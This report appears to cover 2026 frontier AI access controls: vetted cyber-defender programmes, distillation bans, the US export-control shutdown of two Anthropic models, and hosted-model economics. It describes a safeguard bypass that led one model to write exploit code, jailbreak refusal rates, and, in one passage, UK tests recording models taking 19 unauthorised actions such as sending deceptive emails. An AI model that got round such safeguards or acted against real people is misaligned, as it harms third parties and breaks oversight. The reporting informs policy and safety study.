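In April, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). It later restricted both GPT-6 Astra as a whole and the model's most sensitive abilities, but for different lengths of time. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening the safeguards before it set a launch date.

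On 3 September OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for defenders. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI was offering it through the API by the following week, so most customers waited only a few days.

Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities stayed restricted for longer. OpenAI first gave them to a small group of testers responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government. It planned to extend them to more defenders through a part of the programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the model struck the right balance between helping defenders and preventing misuse. Forlini reports that OpenAI declined to name the testers, whereas Anthropic had named Glasswing's launch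 partners.

Google followed a similar plan with Gemini 4 Carbon. On 28 October it gave the model to selected cyber defenders and said it would add others through its Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 partners, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). The programme is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants' security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and can't share or resell it.

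Carbon's restricted period lasted 13 days. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that on 10 November Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month. Google gave no date for people on cheaper plans.

A restriction of a week or two gives a large company time to scan some of its code, but probably not to repair much of it. By June Anthropic had found that confirming, reporting and fixing flaws slowed defenders more than finding them did. The short delays at OpenAI and Google may have been more useful for seeing how the models behaved with a few trusted customers. Longer delays also reduce the provider's sales, and competitors were launching new models every few weeks.

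### Rules against building competing models

A customer who can't get a model's weights may try to train a similar model on its answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit this in their terms, which forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones.

The ban has a commercial purpose, since a rival could otherwise acquire expensive abilities for the price of the tokens. It also matters for structured access, because a copy may have many of the original's abilities without its safeguards, and the original's creator can't monitor the copy's users. Shevlane suggested limiting the number of requests each customer can make, so that no one can collect enough answers to make a copy.

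Such limits don't work well against someone with many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would look normal for a small business. Anthropic didn't sell Claude in China, so its regional rules evidently hadn't kept these developers out. But the accusation rests on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with all three.

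The rule is also hard to apply to more ordinary customers. A firm that trains a small model for its own product may not know whether the provider would consider it a competitor. The terms also bind only the people who accept them, so if a customer publishes a model's answers and someone else trains on them, the provider has no contract with that person. In practice, the ban mainly gives the provider grounds for closing accounts, which it can also use against business rivals.

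### Objections to letting companies choose

Structured access gives a few companies the power to decide who gets important tools. Shevlane accepts that they may not deserve to be trusted with it, especially when they also have products to sell, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Another proposal is a shared service that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use which abilities.

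Shevlane also disputes the idea that publishing a model spreads power evenly. Publishing lets each user run the model but gives nobody a say over how others use it. The benefits may also go mostly to people who are already powerful. The police would still make nearly all the arrests if everyone could buy handcuffs, and an employee can't install workplace surveillance software to watch the boss. This argument is persuasive for surveillance but less so for finding security flaws, because one volunteer with a good model can protect software that millions of people use.

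The selection can also look arbitrary. Anthropic had a sensible criterion for choosing Glasswing partners, but it made the estimates itself. OpenAI hasn't named Astra's testers, so outsiders can't see whom it chose. Anthropic has said that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. For now, applicants can at least see what they need to provide from Anthropic's published list of acceptable evidence. The list doesn't help them if Anthropic misjudges the evidence, and the US government's role in the top tier may worry applicants from other countries.

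Large firms benefited from Glasswing. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the strongest tools. About 200 organisations had access or were about to get it, at most one in a thousand of that number. The 200 included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products in competition with smaller companies that had no access to Mythos. Google's programme has a milder bias, since it asks applicants to go through their Google Cloud account team.

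Anthropic can reply that fixing a flaw in Windows or Linux protects far more people than fixing one in an obscure program, including people who will never qualify for access. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and in October it began offering open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can now apply for Defense Access with a $20 subscription. But the free scans and the Defense Access tier came six months after the largest firms got the model, and the higher tiers remain closed to individuals.

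The restrictions can also hinder independent safety research. A researcher testing whether a model will help with an attack sends the same kind of prompts as an attacker, and may get the same refusals or lose their account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of suspension or legal action was discouraging this work. They asked companies to promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing flaws.

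OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give outside researchers free API credit. Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute for independent access, because the programmes have too little money, include too few kinds of researcher and leave the company in charge. Free credit also doesn't let a researcher look inside a model or turn off its safeguards. Shevlane proposed that a researcher could send the provider a program that analyses a model's internal workings, and the provider would run it and return the results. The researcher would have to trust the provider to run it faithfully.

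Anthropic gave outsiders a limited way to check some of its claims about Mythos. For many flaws that were still unfixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company knew about the flaw in April. This lets outsiders verify individual discoveries, but gives them little evidence about how the model behaves in other respects.

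### Whether vetting reduces harm

Nobody has directly measured how much harm vetting prevents. That would require knowing what people who were refused or never applied would have done with access, and how many of them used another model instead.

There is better evidence that vetted access helps defenders. Glasswing's first partners, roughly 50 of them, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months. But a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and in October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The partners might have found many of these flaws even if the model had been public, although attackers would then have been looking for them too.

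Vetting can prevent misuse only if unvetted people can't get the same help another way. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so anyone who can defeat Fable's safeguards doesn't need to apply for Mythos. Claude Opus 5.5, another public model, came close to Mythos 5.2 on a test of rediscovering known flaws, scoring 81.3 percent with its safeguards off, compared with 89.6 percent for Mythos.

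OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in which testers used tricks to get forbidden cybersecurity help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI also has separate systems that block harmful answers and look for suspicious behaviour across conversations, so an attacker might lose the account first. A skilled attacker might also find tricks that work more often than the average one in the test.

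The checks can't reveal what an applicant intends. AppSec Santa's author describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved that afternoon under an earlier version of the verification programme. The quick approval was good for an honest researcher, but a review that takes a few hours can hardly be thorough. The current checks make it harder to apply under a false name, and linking each account to a real person probably deters some abuse. They would do less to stop a trusted employee who misuses the model or someone who has taken over an approved account, which may be why Anthropic also requires secure logins and frequent changes of API keys.

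Providers could publish more useful evidence from their own records, such as how many applicants they reject, how many approved customers they later suspend, and how often vetted and unvetted accounts attempt the same prohibited tasks. A low rate of misuse among vetted customers would be encouraging, but it could simply mean that people with bad intentions don't apply.

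## How governments have used control over hosted models

A government that can compel a hosted model's developer can decide who uses the model. One order to the developer can end all use within hours, including use through cloud platforms and other firms' apps. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a government can only ban its use and try to find the copies, many of which would be in other countries.

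Power over a hosted model belongs mainly to the country where its creator is based. France could probably stop Anthropic from serving customers in France, but the United States is in a far better position to switch Claude off everywhere. In June 2026, a US government order had the effect of switching off two of Anthropic's models everywhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

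### From a voluntary review to an immediate ban

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing officials to design a voluntary review of the strongest models. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got the model, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The order stated that this part of it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

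A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted organisations. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald).

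Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend all use of both models by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone that night but kept its other models running.

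Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Reuters, which later saw a copy, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying.

The government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

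### Why a rule about foreigners stopped Americans too

The directive required a government licence before any foreign national could use the models. In export law, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the rule barred a Canadian student in Chicago as well as one in Toronto. This is much harder to apply than a list of unsupported countries, because an internet address gives a rough idea of where a request comes from but doesn't show the user's citizenship or residency status.

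API customers were a bigger problem, because a key identifies only the account. Greenberg Traurig notes that requests can also come from companies' internal tools and from agents that call a model automatically. Suppose an American firm has a writing app whose 50,000 users all reach Anthropic under one key. To keep Fable running for its American users, the firm would have had to check every user's citizenship or immigration status, and Anthropic would have had to rely on the results under threat of prosecution. This would have taken weeks, but the order took effect immediately.

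Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could perhaps have kept the models running for a few customers with carefully checked staff. But the order also locked out Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed to run the models or fix the safeguards.

### How access came back

On 26 June the government replaced the nationality test with a list of organisations. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter from Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Quartz (2026) reports roughly 100 approved organisations.

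Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. Officials knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna on the same day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it said that it had shown the government its plans and that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Associated Press described these partners as about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving them one by one. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether the government chose the partners or was only told who they were.

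OpenAI said it didn't want this restriction to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, companies, defenders and partners abroad. The company agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. The public got the models on 9 July, 13 days later.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access on those platforms. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

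Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity.

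Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A customer building on Fable therefore could not judge how likely another shutdown was.

### Who chooses the first customers

In mid-July CNBC reported that a new government programme called Gold Eagle would decide which organisations could join early releases from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then the companies had chosen the members of their own schemes, Glasswing and Daybreak. Quartz, summarising the report, said the companies would now need the government's agreement before including partners in any launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) treats this as a transfer of power from the companies to the government.

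A White House official denied it, saying, "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The June order had invited companies to choose partners jointly with the government, so officials may have seen Gold Eagle as help, but a company that had just seen a competitor lose its two best models would have found it hard to refuse.

The same month, a member of the House of Representatives asked Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June order's procedure (S&P Global, 2026). His answer seems inconsistent with calling the procedure voluntary.

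The White House went through the finished framework with leading AI companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. Citing people briefed on the meetings, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, a company must store the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its employees' access. Limiting employees' access could reduce the risk from models that companies use internally before release. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the July attack on Hugging Face.

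The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found disagreement about whom this helps. Developers of open models avoid the delay, which could help them catch up. But some worry that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that concern Washington most, though reviewing them would have little effect because their creators don't need American permission to publish.

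The secrecy of the White House framework for testing AI models probably helps large companies. A firm that attended the meeting knows roughly what reviewers want, while a smaller competitor has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still secret.

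The list of trusted partners was no clearer. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership that month as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", because members could use the strongest models before the public. A security company left off the list can lose customers to a listed competitor, and can't correct a mistake in its application if it doesn't know the criteria.

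By December 2026 the emergency controls had long since ended. Anyone in a supported country could buy Fable's successor, and vetted organisations could use Mythos's. But Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and Anthropic now reviews applications for its most sensitive access tier with the government. Officials therefore regularly help choose some customers, though no law requires companies to let them.

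### What the US review meant for Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models. Anthropic worked with it on Fable's safeguards before the launch. The institute can examine an American model before release only if the company provides it. If the tests went badly, Britain could restrict the model at home but couldn't withdraw it worldwide.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The reason given was that "they're American companies". If the review took the full 30 days, British testers would have less time to test the models before their public launch, or would start after it.

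That could mean some problems come to light later. In tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the British institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. It had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. American testers might have found the same behaviour, but two teams with different methods are likely to find more problems than one team would.

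### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department issued the June directive as an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain buyers in China. The letters take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation would need. The June letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

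Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in Chicago legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Whether the rule applies to a hosted model depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

| What Commerce might control | Who would lose access | Main legal difficulty |
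|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them | The fewest difficulties, but ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter named the two models, not particular kinds of answer |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The department had treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Commerce chose the broadest option, which has the weakest legal support. Mayer Brown points to official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that said using software in the cloud isn't an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. All three opinions were still on the bureau's website. Earlier, in January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Its supporters evidently thought the bureau needed the extra power, although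 legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might argue that letting people use a model releases its technology. Foreign companies can use distillation to copy a model, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. But the deemed export rule covers only a program's source code, not the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from that version. If the chance of such a laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is unclear why the chance of distillation should make access to a model one.

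Another theory is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because the law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. That could justify a ban on certain answers, but a ban on all use would also block harmless work, such as a Canadian firm summarising contracts. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to separate controlled answers from harmless ones, which was the point on which it and Anthropic disagreed.

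A further difficulty is that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, while the licence requirement applies worldwide. Commerce could argue that a ban limited to those countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agent can pose as a Canadian. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' abilities give some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

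The directive also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. In a letter of 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had carried out the consultation and public notice that the statute requires before it identifies such a technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told the House that other departments had carried out no review and that this kind of directive didn't require one.

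Lawyers differ on how strong the government's legal position was. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the *Harvard Law Review* essay called the directive's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive on 23 June, and a court might have settled the question, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The court may decline to rule on an order that no longer applies, although judges sometimes do rule when the government could easily repeat the order.

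The voluntary review doesn't settle the issue either, because the June order says only that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The order doesn't prevent Commerce from requiring a licence under export law, so the directive conflicted with the order's purpose more clearly than with its wording.

### The case for the shutdown

If a bypass removed Fable's safeguards completely, anyone with an account, including foreign intelligence services, could use Mythos's ability to find and exploit flaws. Officials couldn't know on the first day how fully the Amazon technique bypassed the safeguards. Taking the hosted model offline gave them time to find out, and they could reverse that decision later, as they did, much more easily than anyone could undo an attack on a power grid.

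An account by David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, supports this view. Rozenshtein reports Sacks's claim that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic refused. On this account, export control was a last resort. The House members asked Commerce when it had first raised its concerns and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to act, but when Kessler testified, the public still had only the two sides' conflicting versions.

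Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous. It repeated the tests with older and weaker models, and every one it tried, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed.

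These findings are strong evidence that this one technique gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence that Fable was safe, because someone who finds a minor way past a safeguard may go on to find a more serious one. Anthropic had said at launch that researchers would probably find a general bypass eventually. The same is true of every company's safeguards, so if the possibility of a worse bypass were enough reason to withdraw a model, the government would have had to withdraw GPT-5.5 as well.

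Kessler said the directive rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this kind of assessment. According to Anthropic, researchers there tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what in the original safeguards justified an emergency order. The government may have had intelligence it couldn't publish, but it could have shared more of it with Anthropic privately.

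### The case against it

Many critics objected less to the government's power to stop a model than to how it used that power. Anthropic received a letter without detailed reasons, followed by evidence that the company says was only verbal. Its customers received no notice. The government also didn't disclose its standards, which would have told other developers what they had to fix. Brief secrecy about a bypass can be justified because describing it would help attackers use it, but that doesn't explain the secrecy about standards.

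Without published standards, outsiders can't tell a security decision from a political one. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since early 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. The government's request two weeks later that OpenAI delay a release suggests that Anthropic wasn't the only target, but the government threatened only Anthropic with prosecution. OpenAI's models hadn't gone on sale, which may partly explain the difference. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model".

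The shutdown also took a useful tool away from defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June it partly lifted them, but only for approved American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. Excluding allies can weaken American security, because a flaw in widely used software endangers American users even if the person best placed to fix it lives in Germany. The government could argue that each additional partner increases the risk of a model leaking, but this applies to American partners too.

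Stamos also argued that the shutdown would help China. He called it "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the administration wants to win the race against China (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). A foreign firm that fears losing access overnight has a reason to choose a model it can download, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In July, even Sacks called the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3 "concerning" and warned that this was how America could lose.

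The incentive is real, but it is hard to say how many customers acted on it. Kimi K3 was cheap and nearly as good as the American models, so firms had other reasons to try it. The shutdown lasted 18 days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so some customers could carry on with a weaker one. Customers who use a Chinese model on a Chinese company's servers are also still exposed to government control. They are protected if they hold the weights or can change hosts.

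### What new laws would add

Several critics of the directive want the government to have the power to stop a dangerous model, but under clear rules. Days before the shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such a power, combined with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. In June, Ted Lieu signed the House letter questioning the directive. In July, he and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. Lieu's two positions are consistent, because the letter asked for the standards and evidence behind the directive, and a statute could require both.

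By early December, three larger proposals were pending in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
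| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would most affect customers waiting for a new model. Under the voluntary framework, a company can, at least formally, release a model without the government's permission. The Act would require that permission, so launches might come later. A sudden withdrawal after launch should be less likely, because the government would already have examined the model, but it could still happen. According to the person close to Anthropic, the government had tested Fable and approved its release, yet the letter came three days later.

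The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in regulating the companies themselves, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At the current pace of releases, several generations of models could come out before then.

All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive by private letter. Trahan argued in August that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", but Commerce is a civilian agency. Accountability would therefore depend largely on whether the final law makes the regulator publish its criteria, give reasons and allow appeals, and stops Commerce from using export controls to avoid those duties.

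## Who can afford to build on hosted models

A firm that meets a provider's access rules can start building on a hosted model with a few dollars of credit. It doesn't have to buy chips or hire people to run them, but it pays the provider every time somebody uses its product, so its bill grows roughly in line with use. Ordinary software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to serve to one more customer, so margins usually improve as a firm grows.

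How much this matters depends on the product. SaaStr, a company that runs events and a website for software founders, built two small AI tools. One, which estimates what a start-up is worth, handled 275,000 requests in under a month for less than $50, or about 0.02 cents each. The other, which reviews the slides that founders show to investors, cost about 20 cents per use, a thousand times as much. At the first tool's volume, it would cost $55,000 a month.

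### Renting a hosted model or running an open one

A firm can swap the charge per use for a fixed cost by running an open-weight model itself. If F is the fixed monthly cost in dollars and s is the saving on each million tokens, the break-even volume in millions of tokens a month is:

V = F ÷ s

On each million tokens, the firm saves the hosted price minus what those tokens still cost it. If it rents chips, the rent includes electricity, so it saves close to the full hosted price.

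In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) tested open models on Nvidia H100 chips that Microsoft's cloud rented out at $6.98 an hour each, or about $5,100 for a full month. The table compares that monthly cost with current hosted prices, using Patil's mix of 512 input and 256 output tokens per request and no caching.

| Hosted model replaced | Input / output price | Average per million tokens | Break-even tokens per month | Requests per second, day and night |
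|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.23 | 21.8 billion | 10.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $2.33 | 2.2 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4.67 | 1.1 billion | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $9.33 | 0.5 billion | 0.3 |

The top row is the fairest comparison, because Patil's models were small enough to fit on one or two chips and couldn't do most of the work that people buy Opus for. A larger model needs more chips even to answer one request. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) allows two bytes per parameter, so a model with 200 billion parameters would take up 400 gigabytes and need at least five of these H100s, which would cost about $25,500 a month.

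A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the cost per token falls as use rises. On two H100s, the open model Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and 87 cents at 25 requests a second. Many estimates get this wrong. Patil found that public cost calculators mostly don't account for how busy the chips will be, or leave the user to guess.

Patil's cheapest set-up could handle about 36 requests a second, so the 10.8 requests a second in the top row is achievable if demand is steady. But if all the demand falls within a 40-hour working week and the firm rents the chip all month, it needs about 45 requests a second in those hours, more than the chip can handle. The firm could instead rent the chip only during office hours. Long-term and interruptible rentals cost 30 to 70 percent of the hourly price, which lowers the break-even volume in proportion.

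A firm that buys its own chips also takes the risk that hosted prices will fall. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that the hardware to run Kimi K2, a large open model, costs $240,000 and can produce 507 million tokens a month. If those tokens replaced output from Claude Opus 4, which cost $75 per million at the time, the hardware would pay for itself in just over six months. At Opus 5.5's price of $20, it would take about two years. Both payback times leave out electricity and staff, and assume that the machines run at full capacity throughout working hours.

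Small users gain the least from owning hardware. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculated that, compared with one cheap hosted service, a $2,000 gaming card would take 24 years to pay for itself at a million tokens a day. At 30 million tokens a day, it would take less than ten months. A small firm may still want its own machine for privacy, or so that no host can withdraw the model it uses. If it mainly wants a low price, it will probably pay less by buying an open-weight model by the token from a host that keeps its chips busy with many customers' requests.

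### How heavy users remove the margin

Suppose an application charges a flat $20 a month. Its ordinary users cost an average of $6 each in tokens, but a few heavy users cost $200. If h is the share of heavy users:

average cost = 6 × (1 − h) + 200 × h = 6 + 194h

The average reaches $20 when h is 14 ÷ 194, or 7.2 percent.

| Share of heavy users | Average token cost | Left from each $20 |
|---|---|---|
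| None | $6.00 | $14.00 |
| 1% | $7.94 | $12.06 |
| 3% | $11.82 | $8.18 |
| 5% | $15.70 | $4.30 |
| 7.2% | $20.00 | Nothing |
| 10% | $25.40 | −$5.40 |

The firm also pays for staff, support and card fees. If those come to $8 per user, the profit is gone once heavy users make up 3.1 percent of all users. A flat price tends to attract heavy users, since they get the most for their $20.

The firm doesn't control its supplier's prices either. If the model's price doubled, as it did for two of Google's Gemini 4 models in December, an ordinary user would cost $12 and a heavy user $400, and the $20 would be used up if just 2.1 percent of users were heavy. If the price fell by 90 percent, as it did for some small models during 2026, and people didn't use more, even a heavy user would cost only $20, so heavy use would no longer cause a loss.

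Costs in real products can be much more uneven than in this example. Litterst's *Key Takeaways*, notes from a session with the pricing consultant Ulrik Lehrskov-Schmidt, describes a client with annual revenue of about $200 million, where 0.1 percent of users accounted for 75 percent of the AI cost. At an average cost of $6 per user a month, each of those users would cost $4,500 a month. A later headline on SaaStr gave the share of users as 1 percent, which would reduce the cost of each to $450.

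A cap works well when costs are so uneven. In the example with 5 percent heavy users, stopping each of them at $30 of tokens would lower the average cost from $15.70 to $7.20 without affecting anyone else. Lehrskov-Schmidt suggests acting in stages, such as a warning at $30, half speed at $100 and a cut-off at $200. He prefers limits in dollars to limits on the number of requests, because a new model can change what a request costs. Owen (2026), in *What AI usage brakes mean for your SaaS plan*, reports Lehrskov-Schmidt's estimate that limits affecting about 4 percent of users may solve 60 to 80 percent of a company's cost problem. The estimate is based on one consultant's experience, and the figures will vary between products.

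### Why software firms moved to credits

A credit system gives each customer an allowance that shrinks as they use computing, and charges for more once it runs out. GitHub moved its coding assistant Copilot to credits on 1 June 2026, after agents had made flat-rate requests too expensive to provide. GitHub (2026) acknowledged that it had been covering much of the extra cost. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credits, which subscribers spend at each model's API price. Subscribers who run out now have to buy more credits or stop, whereas before they could carry on with a cheaper model.

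Some subscribers found that their allowance ran out quickly. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) quotes a Copilot user who spent a whole month's allowance and almost $8 more on two answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. The site collects complaints and doesn't claim they are typical, but the figures are plausible for an agent that sends long histories with every call.

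The design company Figma phased in charges for AI use. It introduced credits in December 2025 without enforcing the limits, according to Growth Unhinged, a newsletter on software pricing. Free users got 500 credits a month, worth $12. From March 2026, users who went over their limit had to buy an add-on pack, Fortune (2026) reported. But Figma didn't charge for its new design agent while the agent was in testing. Neely (2026), in *Figma agent pricing ends the free beta*, reports that Figma's cost of revenue rose 117 percent in the June quarter, more than twice as fast as its revenue. Customers began paying for the agent with credits on 6 October.

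Canva, another design company, had more users than it could afford to serve with its new AI tools. *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company slowed the launch of these tools because each task cost too much, and cut its forecast for annual growth by a third, to 20 percent. Free users made this worse. Canva's chief operating officer, Cliff Obrecht, told colleagues that free users had cost very little to serve before AI, according to 董 in *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"*. By August Canva had reduced the cost per task by nearly 90 percent, but users were making three times as many designs. If the number of tasks grew at the same rate, Canva's total cost still fell by about 70 percent.

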